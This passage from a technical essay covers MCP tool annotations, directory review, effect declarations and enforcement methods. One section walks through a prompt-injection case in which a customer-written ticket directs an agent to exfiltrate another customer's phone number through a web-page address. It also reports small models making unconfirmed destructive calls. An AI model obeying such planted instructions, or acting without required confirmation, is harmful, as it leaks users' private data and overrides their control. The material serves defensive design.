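Yao and colleagues then combined each of the 269 tools with each host and worked out whether anyone would have to approve a destructive call. With the 25 applications, nobody would in 60.7% of the combinations, or 47.5% after adding the seven closed-source applications. They also calculated the effect of two changes in how hosts behave:

| Behaviour of the 25 applications | Destructive tools: no approval | Flagged but harmless tools: user asked |
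|---|---|---|
| current defaults | 60.7% | 32.5% |
| every host shows the server's questions | 56.7% | 35.2% |
| every host asks unless a tool is marked read-only or non-destructive | 5.4% | 82.6% |

Showing users the server's questions helps little because so few servers send any. The host would close most of the gap by asking the user about every tool that isn't marked as safe. Server authors wouldn't need to do anything new, since the schema already treats an unlabelled tool as destructive.

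The remaining 5.4% are combinations in which the server labels a destructive tool read-only or non-destructive and doesn't ask for confirmation itself. The host would rely on the label and run the tool. The share is the same for applications and for all 41 hosts because differences in their current defaults no longer affect the result.

Some of these labels are correct by the schema's definition. Yao and colleagues count sending a message as destructive, so an author who follows the schema and labels an e-mail tool as additive can be counted in the 5.4%. Two human annotators also checked 60 tools and considered a few actions that the language models had judged destructive, such as renaming a project, to be reversible or harmless. However, adding the destructive tools that the program had not flagged raises the share to at least 10.6% for all hosts.

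A host could reduce the remaining risk by skipping confirmation only for tools labeled read-only. It would then ask the user before sending an e-mail, even if the e-mail tool was labeled non-destructive, but it would also ask before posting every harmless comment.

The main drawback of the stricter rule is the number of questions users would have to answer. The share of harmless combinations that require one would rise from about a third to more than four fifths. This figure covers only tools that looked destructive enough for the program to flag. The rule would also require a question for every simple lookup whose author left out the annotations. Yao and colleagues recorded whether a host asks a question, but not whether users read it. If users approve half of all harmful calls without reading, each question prevents half as much harm, and the break-even share in the calculation above rises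 from 17% to about 35%.

The 5.4% might also rise if hosts adopted the rule. Most open-source hosts now ignore annotations, so an author gains little by attaching a false one. If a read-only label reliably meant that users were not asked about a tool, authors would have a reason to apply it falsely. Some might only want to interrupt their users less, but their false labels would make the annotation just as unreliable.

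### What the directories require

If a host cannot judge a server's author, it may be able to rely on someone else who has checked the server. OpenAI and Anthropic run directories from which users add servers to ChatGPT or Claude, and both review annotations as part of listing a server.

OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require an explicit true or false for `readOnlyHint`, `destructiveHint` and `openWorldHint` on every tool. They don't require `idempotentHint`, but they ask that tools be safe to retry where possible, or otherwise indicate when a retry could repeat an effect. An explicit value shows that the tool's author has at least considered whether the label applies, though it doesn't change what the label means.

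OpenAI also defines the fields more fully than the MCP schema, partly in the guidelines and partly in OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*. This settles several cases that the schema leaves open:

| Case | MCP schema | OpenAI's directory |
|---|---|---|
| sending an e-mail that nobody can recall | additive, so not destructive | destructive |
| overwriting a value that someone can restore | authors disagree | destructive |
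| irreversible harm that occurs only indirectly | not covered | destructive |
| a private workspace on another company's computers | not covered | may count as closed-world |

Under the rule on indirect harm, the tracker's vendor would have to mark `close_ticket` as destructive if closing a ticket triggers an e-mail to the customer. The vendor can do that only if it knows about the company's e-mail rule, and the same label may have to cover many companies.

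OpenAI's pages don't fully agree. Under the guidelines, being able to undo an action is not enough to justify a non-destructive label. But *Build an MCP server* reserves the destructive label for outcomes that are irreversible or hard to reverse, which would exclude closing a ticket that anyone can reopen. The review requirements also list writing logs among the actions that make a tool not read-only. This strict reading would deny the read-only label to nearly every remote tool, which OpenAI presumably doesn't intend.

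For the review, an automated scan fetches the tool definitions and reports problems to the developer. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, the developer must also supply a working test account, five test cases in which the tools should act, three in which they should not, and a video. Developers can appeal a rejection. The guidelines no longer ask developers to justify each annotation in writing, but the review requirements still describe such justifications.

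Anthropic's checklist for its directory requires every tool to have a title, and to set `readOnlyHint: true` if it only reads or `destructiveHint: true` if it modifies or deletes data. In Claude, a tool marked read-only can run without a confirmation for each call, while one marked destructive always prompts for confirmation. The checklist counts any modification as destructive, which is simpler and more cautious than the schema's definition.

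Anthropic also rejects tools that mix reading and writing, such as a general `api_request` tool that accepts both GET and DELETE as an argument. The developer has to split such a tool into a reading tool and one or more writing tools, and describing the difference in the tool's text is not enough. This rule partly solves the problem of one label having to cover many calls.

Most listed servers receive only a light, automatic scan, which admits them as "Community" connectors. Anthropic later selects some for "Verified" review, in which people test each tool. In its explanation of the labels, Anthropic writes that verification "isn't a security audit", and the tools run the same way under either label. Claude shows the user a reminder before connecting a Community server, but after that, a read-only hint apparently has the same effect as it would on a Verified server. This falls short of the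 graduated trust that the protocol's maintainers recommend.

A functional test can show that a tool works as described, but it is less suited to showing that the tool does nothing else. A reviewer who calls `get_ticket` receives a ticket. If the server also records the time of the call in a database the reviewer cannot see, the test result is the same. Directory review is therefore better at catching a deletion tool marked read-only than a reading tool with a hidden side effect. Such review is still very valuable, because obvious mistakes usually do the most harm.

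### Changes after approval

An approval applies to a server as it was at the time, but hosts rely on its labels for months afterwards. When the author of a remote server installs new code, every user gets it at the next call. The two directories handle such changes differently:

| Change after approval | OpenAI's directory | Anthropic's directory |
|---|---|---|
| new tool | unavailable until it passes automated checks | available without resubmission |
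| new description or annotation | old version stays in use until the new one passes | takes effect without resubmission |
| new code behind the same definition | takes effect immediately | takes effect immediately |

OpenAI scans published servers daily and compares each tool's description, schema and annotations with the approved version. This is a recent change. In the August 2026 forum thread *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, a developer was still told to submit a new version for review whenever a tool's description changed. Under Anthropic's current instructions, developers change a server's tools simply by installing the new version. An earlier version of that page, *Manage your listing after publishing*, added that there was "no scheduled re-review". Anthropic's directory policy provides for "initial and ongoing reviews" but gives no timetable.

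Neither directory prevents the change in the last row. OpenAI keeps a copy of the approved definition but not of the server's code, so a daily comparison of definitions cannot detect a change in what the code does. If the tracker's vendor makes `get_ticket` record each viewing and forgets to change the annotation, the scan finds nothing new. If the vendor does correct the annotation to `readOnlyHint: false`, the new code runs immediately, but ChatGPT keeps using the old label until a scan finds the new one and it passes the checks. The vendor can shorten this delay by requesting a scan immediately.

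Kraishan measured how often servers change what they publish about themselves. The study copied the whole official registry in August 2026, which then held 21,643 servers, and compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers with more than one:

| Change between versions | Share of the 8,900 servers |
|---|---|
| any change to the description, packages or network address | 51.1% |
| a "silent" change, in which the identifiers stay the same but the meaning or destination changes | 40.6% |
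| of these, a reworded description | 36.4% |
| of these, a move to a different host computer | 4.2% |

The figure for silent changes is less alarming than it sounds because it counts every reworded description, even a corrected spelling mistake, and a server can fall into both of the last two groups. Over eleven months, 3,242 servers, or 15% of the whole registry, had a new description, which is compatible with the lower share that Bharti found over 89 days.

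The 370 servers that moved to a different host deserve more attention, because requests to the same name now go to another machine. Kraishan considers most of these moves "surely routine migrations", but neither the registry nor the protocol lets a client distinguish a routine move from somebody else taking over the name.

Changes also come early, with a median time to the first change of less than a day among servers that changed at all. Many of these early changes are probably new authors fixing mistakes in their first release, but they mean that a review on the first day often describes a version that no longer exists.

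None of these figures count changed annotations. The registry stores no tool definitions, so comparing its versions does not reveal whether a server has changed a label, added a tool or removed one. Changes in the code are even harder to detect. Kraishan's percentages therefore show how much the population of servers changes, but not how quickly labels become false.

The break-even risk in the earlier calculation was 1%. Suppose a review has reduced the risk behind a read-only label to 0.12%, and each month 0.1% of the labelled tools acquire a harmful effect without a new label. After about nine months the risk reaches 1% and the host should ask again, even though no label has changed and each was accurate enough when the reviewer approved it. Nobody has measured the real rate, but at 0.01% a month the risk would take more than seven years to reach 1%.

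Kraishan recommends that the registry store each version of a server's tool definitions, and that clients require the user's consent when a server moves to a new host. Until then, a client can record the address and package it first used and warn the user if either changes. Claude already does something similar for addresses. According to Anthropic, if a provider changes the address in its directory listing, existing connections keep using the old one until the user removes the connector and adds it again.

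For a server that runs on the user's own computer, the client can also record a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the contents of the package. If the digest hasn't changed, the package's code hasn't either, so a reviewer's verdict on it remains largely valid, except where the code relies on other packages or online services that can change. The client can't do this for a remote server. It can check that the address and the tool definitions are the same, but it has to trust the author that the code behind them still fits the labels. When a mistake would have serious consequences, the maintainers advise hosts to rely on controls such as sandboxes and network restrictions instead.

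## Declarations that say more than four booleans

Even a host that completely trusts the ticket tracker's author gets only 17 of the 38 frame axioms from the four hints. A richer declaration could supply the other 21. Researchers have proposed declarations that name what a call changes or what it needs beforehand, and contributors to MCP have proposed new fields and a way to ask about a particular call.

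### Footprints

EffectWorld, which Kovalenko and Redchych published in October 2026, is a simulated office with 18 tools for contacts, a calendar, e-mail and tasks. Each tool has an idempotence flag and one of four effects, and each effect implies a rule for the agent:

| Effect | Meaning | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| pure | computes a result from its arguments alone | skip the call if the value is already known |
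| read | looks at the state without changing it | don't repeat it unless a write came in between |
| write | makes a change that someone can correct later | read the state first |
| destructive | deletes data, reaches other people or moves money | propose it and wait for the user's confirmation |

The line between "write" and "destructive" depends on an action's consequences. Sending an e-mail only adds a message to the mailbox, but it counts as destructive here because the recipients have read it. Closing a ticket that anyone can reopen is a write, regardless of how the database stores the change.

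Each tool also has a footprint, which names the resources it reads and writes as patterns over its arguments. For example, `update_event` reads and writes `event:{event_id}`, while `find_events` reads `event:*`, meaning any event. Declarations in this style for the tracker might be as follows, assuming that only staff can read the comments:

| Tool | Effect | Idempotent | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
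| `get_ticket` | read | yes | `ticket:{id}`, `comments:{id}` | nothing |
| `add_comment` | write | no | `ticket:{id}` | `comments:{id}` |
| `close_ticket` | write | yes | `ticket:{id}` | `ticket:{id}` |
| `delete_ticket` | destructive | yes | `ticket:{id}` | `ticket:{id}`, `comments:{id}` |

If customers could read the comments too, `add_comment` would reach other people and count as destructive.

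Let W be the set of resources that the call t(x) writes. If the footprint is complete, the following holds for every fact F that depends only on resources outside W:

F(do(t(x), s)) ≡ F(s)

This is the closed-world formula with the missing part filled in, because the author has now named the domain. In the tracker, whether a ticket exists and whether it is open depend on `ticket:{id}`, and the comment depends on `comments:{id}`. The notification, the release and the billing depend on resources that none of the four tools writes. Counting as before gives:

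| Tool | Frame axioms needed | From the MCP labels | From the footprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| `get_ticket` | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| `add_comment` | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| `close_ticket` | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| `delete_ticket` | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The footprints supply 36 of the 38 axioms. The other two concern whether a ticket still exists after someone closes it. The footprint doesn't settle this because `ticket:{id}` covers both the ticket's existence and its status. Declaring a write to `ticket:{id}.status` only, as JML's `assignable` clause allows for individual fields, would supply these two axioms as well.

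Because the placeholder in braces stands for a single ticket, the footprint of a call that closes ticket 12 in a tracker with 500 tickets also implies that the other 499 stay unchanged. If a program analyses the call before the ticket number is known, the pattern becomes `ticket:*`, and the footprint no longer rules out changes to the other tickets.

Footprints also let EffectWorld use the conflict rule from type-and-effect systems to decide which calls may run in parallel. An agent can close ticket 12 while commenting on ticket 15, but it cannot close ticket 12 and comment on it at the same time, because one call writes a resource that the other reads.

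A footprint does not describe the change itself. An agent that knows only that `close_ticket` writes the status of ticket 12 cannot tell what the new status will be, so it must still get the effect axiom from the tool's description.

### Judging an agent by the declarations

The declarations also let a program check an agent's conduct without asking people or another model for a verdict. EffectWorld's verifier replays the agent's calls on a fresh copy of the starting state and applies three rules: a destructive call must follow a proposal that the user confirmed, the agent must not repeat a write that isn't idempotent, and it must read a resource before changing it. In the tracker, the verifier would judge four sequences of calls like this:

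| Calls | Verdict |
|---|---|
| read ticket 12, close ticket 12 | safe |
| close ticket 12 without reading it | unsafe: the agent changed something it had not looked at |
| read ticket 12, add the same comment twice | unsafe: it repeated a non-idempotent write |
| read ticket 12, delete it without asking | unsafe: the user confirmed nothing |

The verifier also marks a task as failed if anything outside the task's goal has changed. A small open model, Qwen3-4B, changed unrelated things in 10% of office tasks before Kovalenko and Redchych trained it.

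A second program uses the footprints to remove unnecessary calls. If an agent reads ticket 12, comments on ticket 15 and reads ticket 12 again, the program deletes the second reading. It applies the frame axiom that ticket 12 stays the same if no call writes to it. On the office tasks, deliberately wasteful plans averaged 4.52 calls and the best plans 2.11, and the program always reduced the wasteful plans to the same number of calls as the best one. But the program assumes that only the agent changes anything. On a shared tracker, a colleague may have closed ticket 12 between the two readings, and the agent would need the second reading to find out.

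### Whether models act on declared effects

A declaration can help a verifier or a host even if the model never sees it. Kovalenko and Redchych provide some evidence on whether it also changes what the model does. They trained Qwen3-4B on correct solutions to the office tasks, mixed with public examples of tool use. The system prompt told the model to confirm irreversible actions, but the model did not see which tools were destructive. On new office tasks, training raised the success rate from 53% to 99%. The original model made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls in 498 tasks, and the trained one made almost none.

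They then gave the models an online shop with 17 tools that had not appeared in training. Here the destructive calls place an order, cancel one or request a refund:

| Model | Tasks completed | Unconfirmed destructive calls in 547 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| original | 74.4% | 7 |
| trained, effects hidden | 82.6% | 24 |
| trained, effects shown in the tool descriptions | 83.9% | 19 |

Training made the model better at shopping but less careful with money. It had apparently learned to ask before using particular office tools rather than before irreversible actions in general. Showing the effects was meant to correct this but brought only a small improvement, from 24 to 19. On a related measure, total violations of the three rules per task, Kovalenko and Redchych found no statistically significant difference (a reduction of 0.031, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 0.062 to an increase of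 0.002). However, the share of purchases that the model made after a confirmation rose from 32% to 50%.

The same training also increased unconfirmed calls in three other small models, from 1 to 45, from 2 to 6 and from 2 to 39. The low starting counts are weak evidence of caution, because the original models completed at most 14% of the shopping tasks and so rarely got as far as paying.

The experiment doesn't establish that models ignore annotations. The version with visible effects had also seen renamed tools in a third of its office examples, so its results can't be attributed to either change alone. The original model, the most careful of the three, was never tested with visible effects. All the models had at most four billion parameters, far fewer than the models in most commercial agents, and a stronger model might well ask before calling a tool marked "destructive", even without special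 training. The experiment does show that adding an effect to a tool's description isn't enough to make a small model follow a rule about effects. Kovalenko and Redchych also report that annotations often never reach the model, which receives only the tool's name, description and parameters. In that case, only the host can act on them.

### Preconditions and effects, written or learned

A footprint shows where a call may make changes, but an agent choosing its next step also needs to know what a tool requires and what it achieves. STRIPS described actions this way, and *Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) adapts its format to agents. Each "contract" lists the facts that must hold before the call, the facts the call produces, a risk level and, optionally, a cost.

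Suppose the ticket tracker also has a search tool, `find_tickets`. A user asks the agent to close the ticket about the broken login, without giving its number:

| Tool | Requires | Produces | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| `find_tickets` | search words | ticket number | low |
| `close_ticket` | ticket number | closed ticket | medium |
| `delete_ticket` | ticket number | deleted ticket | high |

A filter can use these contracts to show the model only the tool it needs next. At first the agent has only search words, so the filter shows `find_tickets`. Once the agent has the ticket number, the filter shows `close_ticket`. It never shows `delete_ticket`, because deleting a ticket isn't a step toward the goal.

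Nobody has written such contracts for most tools, so Babu and Iyer had language models infer them for 100 invented tools. A model received some evidence about a tool and filled in the contract, and a program then translated its wording into a fixed vocabulary and rejected invalid entries. They compared the results with the correct contracts, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement for the first two columns:

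| Evidence | Preconditions | Effects | Risk level correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| name | 0.77 | 0.86 | 63% |
| name and description | 0.72 | 0.86 | 67% |
| the same with the schema | 0.99 | 0.80 | 67% |
| the same with documentation | 1.00 | 0.77 | 67% |

With more documentation, models wrote better preconditions but worse effects, partly because documentation describes results for human readers. For example, several models wrote that a calendar search produces a list of events, but the next tool needed the identifier of one event. Records of actual calls, with the state before and after each, supplied such details. Given both documentation and records, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on preconditions and 0.98 on effects.

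Babu and Iyer then checked whether the filter would offer the right next tool at each of 283 steps. With contracts that Opus had learned from documentation alone, it did so in 84.1% of steps. In 7.8% it offered no tool at all, leaving the agent stuck. With contracts learned from records, it was right every time. Finally, four models worked through 102 tasks:

| Tools shown to the model | Success | Tokens per task |
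|---|---|---|
| all 100 | 77.5% | 26,172 |
| five chosen by keyword | 62.0% | 4,482 |
| one, chosen with the correct contracts | 99.0% | 2,532 |
| one, chosen with learned contracts | 98.0% | 2,528 |

These figures support using contracts to choose tools, but the test conditions made the contracts easier to learn. The records came mainly from successful runs in the same benchmark, so they probably contained just the effects that its tasks needed. The tools were simulated, and every contract used a vocabulary that someone had prepared in advance.

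Unlike STRIPS operators, the contracts also have no delete list, which matters for the frame problem. They include the facts a call produces but not the facts it makes false. The contract for `close_ticket` can state that the call produces a closed ticket, but not that the ticket is no longer open. An agent that planned from these contracts alone would never expect one call to undo the result of an earlier one.

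Learning from records has an advantage over any declaration by the tool's author because a company's records include the effects of its own rules. If they show whether the customer was notified, a program can learn that closing a ticket causes a notification, although the vendor's code contains no such rule. Rare effects are harder to learn. Suppose one closure in 20 closes the last open ticket of a milestone and therefore schedules a release. The chance that 20 randomly chosen records include no such case is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In that case, the learned contract would omit the call's most serious effect. Babu and Iyer acknowledge that records can miss rare behaviour and recommend that people review the contracts of high-risk tools.

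### Labels for a particular call

MCP's contributors have tried to improve the annotations through Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs), which suggest changes to the protocol. In *SEP-1862*, Sam Morrow of GitHub (SamMorrowDrums, 2025) addresses the problem that one label has to cover every call to a tool. The proposal's example is `manage_files`, which must be labelled destructive even though it can also just read a file. Morrow argues that this leads to unnecessary confirmation dialogues and makes models avoid useful tools.

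Under the proposal, a host could send a new message, `tools/resolve`, with the tool's name and the arguments for the planned call. The server would reply with a tool definition whose annotations fit those arguments. For `manage_files` with the action "read", it would set `readOnlyHint: true`. The ordinary annotations would still describe the worst case, and hosts that do not support the new message could keep using them.

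This would largely solve the problem with `execute_sql`, provided that the server can analyse the query reliably. It could also help where the effect depends on the state of the world, since a server could check whether a file exists before answering, but the answer may be out of date by the time of the call. The reply would still be limited to the same four hints. For the last open ticket of a milestone, the server could return at most "destructive", because there is no field for the release.

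One reviewer of SamMorrowDrums's proposal pointed out that the reply repeats the tool's input schema, so a server could return a schema that makes the proposed arguments invalid. Another contributor suggested a related hint for how quickly a tool's data changes, with values such as `immutable`. That would give agents some of the information that PostgreSQL's volatility categories provide and MCP's read-only label lacks.

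### Why two harmless tools can be dangerous together

The other main proposal concerns a danger that no frame axiom describes, which the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". It arises when an agent has access to private data, reads content from untrusted sources, and can communicate with the outside world. Language models cannot reliably distinguish their user's instructions from instructions hidden in a document, so an attacker who controls one piece of text can try to make the agent read private data and send it out. According to the March 2026 post by the Model Context Protocol maintainers, researchers demonstrated such an attack using a malicious description in a calendar event, a calendar server, and a tool that runs code.

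In the tracker, two read-only tools are enough:

| Tool | Private data | Untrusted content | Outside communication | Likely labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `get_ticket` | yes | yes, since customers write the tickets | no | read-only, closed-world |
| fetching a web page | no | yes | yes, since the address can contain data | read-only, open-world |

A customer could submit a ticket that tells the agent to look up another customer's phone number and then fetch a web page whose address contains that number. If the agent obeys, the website's owner receives the number. This harm occurs even though neither call changes a ticket and all the frame axioms about the tracker hold. A host that runs read-only tools without asking would allow both calls.

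The risk therefore depends on the session, meaning everything the agent can use and has read while working on a task. The maintainers note that users routinely combine tools from several servers, whose authors may not know of one another. No author can label the combined risk, but a host could work it out if each tool had three flags, one for each of Willison's conditions. The host would only have to check whether each flag is set on at least one tool.

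None of the four existing hints covers private data, and `openWorldHint` combines untrusted content with outside communication. The unofficial MCP Blog discusses splitting outside communication into a separate `egressHint`. Even with that hint, a closed-world label on `get_ticket` could hide the fact that strangers write the tickets.

SEP-1913, *Trust and Sensitivity Annotations*, would attach flags to results as well as to tools. GitHub and OpenAI contributors wrote it after running into gaps in production. Its fields mark results as sensitive, private, from an open world or possibly malicious, and record where the data came from. A search result can have separate flags for each item. During a session, flags accumulate: once the agent has read something sensitive, the session counts as sensitive until it ends. A host could then apply a rule that asks the user before any outside communication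 if the agent has seen both private and untrusted data:

| Call | Private data so far | Untrusted content so far | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| fetch the product manual from the web | no | yes | runs it |
| read ticket 12 | yes | yes | runs it |
| fetch another web page | yes | yes | asks the user |

The drawback is that flags last for the whole session. A support agent's job is to read customers' tickets and write to customers, so this rule would require a question for nearly every e-mail. Flagging individual results would help a little, because a ticket without personal data need not count as private. Starting a new session for each ticket would help more, because an instruction hidden in one ticket could not reach the data in another.

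### Where the proposals stand

By 5 December 2026, none of these proposals had become part of the protocol. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated April 2026, set up an interest group to examine them, with facilitators from GitHub and OpenAI. It listed SEP-1862, SEP-1913 and SEP-1984 (*Comprehensive Tool Annotations*, a broader set for company policies and user interfaces) as "Draft". At the end of November, the protocol's index of accepted and final proposals included none of the three. Contributors have written some code, however. In April, for instance, kapil8811 submitted a Python kit for SEP-1913, in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, with labels that distinguish medical data, financial data and credentials.

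The interest group can only make recommendations. Under Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, a proposal needs a sponsor, normally a working group, before formal review. If no working group covers the subject, an interest group has to start one first. The protocol's roadmap of 16 November schedules the next release for 30 March 2027 and requires accepted proposals to be complete about two and a half months earlier. Tool annotations are not among the roadmap's listed priorities, and proposals outside those priorities face a longer queue and a stricter test. The March release is therefore very unlikely to include any of the three.

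### More fields, more mistakes

There is a good case for this slow pace. Many authors don't fill in the four fields they already have, and each new field is another chance to be wrong. If an author gets each field right 98% of the time and the mistakes are independent, all four fields will be right for about 92% of tools. With ten fields, all would be right for only about 82%.

Hosts may also ignore the new fields. Of the 25 open-source applications that Yao and colleagues examined, only one used annotations to decide whether to ask the user about an ordinary call. In March 2026, according to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers, no MCP client let users filter tools by annotation or showed annotations in its approval prompts. About 17% of users used GitHub's read-only mode, the nearest equivalent. The maintainers explain that developers of autonomous agents regard confirmations as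 friction and prefer to isolate the agent, while large companies want more annotations than exist. Most implementers haven't adopted another set of optional MCP fields, which describe the audience and priority of content, and these fields may be removed, according to the protocol's roadmap.

One maintainer, Jonathan Hefner, objected to an early version of SEP-1984 that it was unclear how a client would behave differently because of the new annotations. This became the first of five questions that the Model Context Protocol maintainers propose asking about any new annotation. Two others ask whether it is useful without trust and whether it helps a client reason about combinations of tools. The declarations discussed here do quite differently on these three:

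| Declaration | What a host could do with it | Useful from an untrusted author? | Helps with combinations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| footprint | run separate calls in parallel; show the user what a call may change | only the entries it contains, not the omissions | yes, by comparing footprints |
| preconditions and effects | offer only the tools needed next | hardly | yes, by linking one tool's effects to the next tool's needs |
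| labels for a particular call | ask only about the harmful calls | only when they add caution | no |
| sensitivity flags | restrict outside communication | only when they add caution | yes |

The maintainers also ask whether the information could go into `_meta`, an existing field for servers' own data. A company that runs both the host and the servers could publish footprints there without waiting for the protocol to change. Other hosts could not interpret them, but the company could test whether footprints are worth the effort. The maintainers' last question is whether an annotation is really a contract that someone has to enforce. This counts against offering footprints as hints, because a frame axiom is useful only if it is true.

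What the author has to decide for each field matters more than the number of fields. A programmer can check whether a tool writes to `comments:{id}` by reading the code or by comparing the data before and after a call. Deciding whether the tool is "destructive" takes judgement, as the disagreement over `mv` showed. Babu and Iyer's results are consistent with this difference. With a schema, models inferred preconditions almost perfectly, but they matched the benchmark's risk level only two thirds of the time. A footprint is longer than a label, but it may well contain fewer disputable entries.

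### Effects that the author does not know

Even an honest, careful author can declare only the effects they know about. Suppose the tracker's vendor declares that `close_ticket` writes `ticket:{id}.status` and nothing else. The declaration is correct for the vendor's code and supplies all ten frame axioms for the call. But at the company with the two automatic rules, the axioms about the customer and the release are false. MCP's destructive label supplied none of the ten axioms, so it implied nothing false about either.

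Footprints thus bring back the weakness of the STRIPS rule, since if a declaration omits an effect, an agent will wrongly but confidently assume that it will not happen. The vendor could guard against this by adding a wildcard for anything a customer's rules might touch, but that would remove most of the guarantees.

A server could do better by combining the vendor's footprint with the rules of the particular installation. It would start with the resource that the call writes, look for rules that a change to this resource can trigger, add the resources that those rules write, and repeat until it found nothing new:

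| Step | Resources in the footprint |
|---|---|
| vendor's declaration | `ticket:{id}.status` |
| after the e-mail rule | `ticket:{id}.status`, `notices:{id}` |
| after the release rule | `ticket:{id}.status`, `notices:{id}`, `releases` |

This simplified form of Thielscher's procedure ignores the rules' conditions, so the footprint includes the release even when other tickets in the milestone are open. This makes the agent less certain about the release but doesn't lead it to a false prediction about it. The method works only for rules that the server can read. If the e-mail prompts the customer to cancel a contract, or a webhook starts a program at another company, the tracker's footprint has no name for the resource that changes.

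## Checking and enforcing a declared effect

A footprint with a missing entry is dangerous because nothing stops the tool from making the omitted change. Even a true declaration is what the Model Context Protocol maintainers call a hint, not a contract, until something enforces it. They advise client developers to base safety guarantees on "deterministic controls", which don't depend on what a tool's author has declared.

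Engineers can check or enforce a declared effect in four main ways. They can inspect the tool's code before publishing it, remove the tool's ability to do anything else, observe what a call changes, or hold the changes back until someone approves them. Each method covers different effects, but none covers every effect a call could have.

### Checking the code before publication

Checking the code can cover every possible call, including rare ones that no test would include. Compilers do this in type-and-effect systems, and DCIChecker does a looser check of MCP tools by having a language model read the code. It needs a model because the tools' descriptions are in ordinary language. A conventional program can find the line that deletes a file, but it can't determine whether "tidies up the workspace" includes deletion. With a footprint, much of the comparison would be mechanical, since any statement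 that writes to the comments table would need a matching entry in the footprint.

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) uses models to write the declaration instead of checking one. One model reads a server's code five times, each time drafting a list of the capabilities the server needs from a fixed vocabulary of 18, such as reading files or running system commands. A stronger model merges the drafts. The team did this for 296 popular MCP servers and sent 96 of the results to the developers. Those who replied accepted 80.9% without changes and found no capability missing from the vocabulary.

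About one list in five contains an error, which is a lot, but the consequences depend on the kind of error. If a program enforces the list, an unnecessary entry lets the server do more than it needs to, while a missing entry makes the server fail, which somebody will probably notice.

A code check covers only the code the checker has, so a check of the vendor's `close_ticket` would miss the company's e-mail and release rules.

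### Removing the ability to write

The tracker's `get_ticket` only needs to read. Its server probably connects to the database with an account that can also write, because the same server offers `close_ticket`. An administrator can create a second account, which PostgreSQL calls a role:

```sql
CREATE ROLE ticket_reader LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON tickets, comments TO ticket_reader;
```

If `get_ticket` uses only this account, the database rejects any attempt by its code to insert, change or delete a row in the tracker's tables. The read-only label is then true of those tables, even if the tool's author was careless. If a programmer later adds a line that records when somebody last viewed a ticket, the next call to the tool will fail, and the programmer must either remove the line or change both the role and the label.

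A read-only transaction offers similar protection for a single piece of work, because PostgreSQL rejects commands that change permanent tables while the transaction is open. Using both is worthwhile because the role applies to every call, even if a programmer forgets about it, and the transaction also covers stored functions that run with their owner's permissions instead of the caller's.

Permissions can partly enforce a footprint for a tool that writes. The command `GRANT UPDATE (status) ON tickets` lets an account change the status column and no other, much like JML's `assignable t.status`. But the grant covers the status of every ticket, so it would not stop a faulty tool from closing ticket 13 instead of ticket 12.

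Database permissions do not control a server's cache, log files or requests to other services. Controlling those requires confining the whole program. AgentBound runs each local MCP server in a container, an isolated environment that starts without any permissions. The server's list of capabilities determines what kinds of access it may request, and the user approves specific cases, such as reading one folder. The container then makes that folder available as read-only, and its firewall allows connections only to approved hosts.

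Bühler and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes documentation for a program. Its file server may read the source code but write only to the README file. If the model tries to overwrite the source code, for whatever reason, the attempt fails. The container added an average delay of 0.6 milliseconds.

These restrictions apply to a whole server, and they work only with resources that the container can distinguish. If the tracker runs on another company's computers, the firewall has to allow connections to the tracker's address, which both `get_ticket` and `delete_ticket` use. The tracker can distinguish the two requests, so it has to enforce the difference, for example by issuing an access token that is valid only for reading.

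A simpler method is to withhold the tools that write, as GitHub's read-only mode does. The model cannot call a tool that the server doesn't offer, so nobody has to approve anything. But someone still has to sort the tools into those that read and those that write, which takes the same judgement as applying the read-only label. Also using a read-only token protects against sorting mistakes.

Permissions also restrict only the program that has them. When `close_ticket` changes a ticket's status as intended, the change can trigger a separate mail program that e-mails the customer using its own account. Tighter limits on the tool's account would not prevent this. The problem is smaller for tools that only read, because reads trigger few automatic rules.

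### Previews and comparisons

A preview, or dry run, shows what a call would change without making the change permanent. For `close_ticket`, the server can make the change in a database transaction and then cancel it:

```sql
BEGIN;
UPDATE tickets SET status = 'closed' WHERE id = 12;
-- compare the tables with their earlier contents
ROLLBACK;
```

Suppose ticket 12 is the last open one in its milestone. The release rule is a trigger in the tracker's database, and a separate program checks every minute for newly closed tickets and sends the e-mails. The preview shows the new status and the scheduled release, because the trigger runs inside the transaction. It doesn't show the e-mail, because other programs can't see a change until its transaction is committed, and the preview's transaction never is. An agent that assumed the preview was complete would again conclude that the customer won't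 get an e-mail.

The company could instead make the call in a copy of its systems and compare the state before and after:

| Result of closing ticket 12 | Cancelled transaction | Copy of tracker and mail program |
|---|---|---|
| ticket closed | shown | shown |
| release scheduled | shown | shown |
| e-mail to the customer | not shown | shown |
| customer's reaction | not shown | not shown |

The copy has to store outgoing mail in a file, since otherwise the test would send a real e-mail to a real customer.

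*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to commands on the user's own computer. The software copies the working folder, runs the command in the copy, and lists every file the command created, changed or deleted, along with any changed permissions. Such a comparison would have caught the file-saving tool's undeclared permission change.

An annotation has to hold for all arguments x and all situations s, whereas a preview compares F(do(t(x), s)) with F(s) for one call in one situation. A preview can therefore show that closing the tenth ticket schedules a release while closing the first nine did not. But the result may be out of date by the time the agent makes the real call, for instance if a colleague has since added a ticket to the milestone.

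*TomasuLLM* (2026) deals with this problem in a system that runs tool calls early to save time. Before the system makes an early result visible, it checks that the agent's chosen action has not changed, that everything the call read is still current, and that the effects still apply. This works only if the tool always does the same thing with the same data and the system has a complete record of what the tool read.

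Some services offer previews of their own, such as price quotes. Trofimov and Novikov recommend them when an agent has to check a condition before it commits to anything. With quotes for the flight and the hotel, the agent that overspent its travel budget would have found the problem before booking either. A temporary reservation also keeps the room available, but it is a real effect that other customers may notice.

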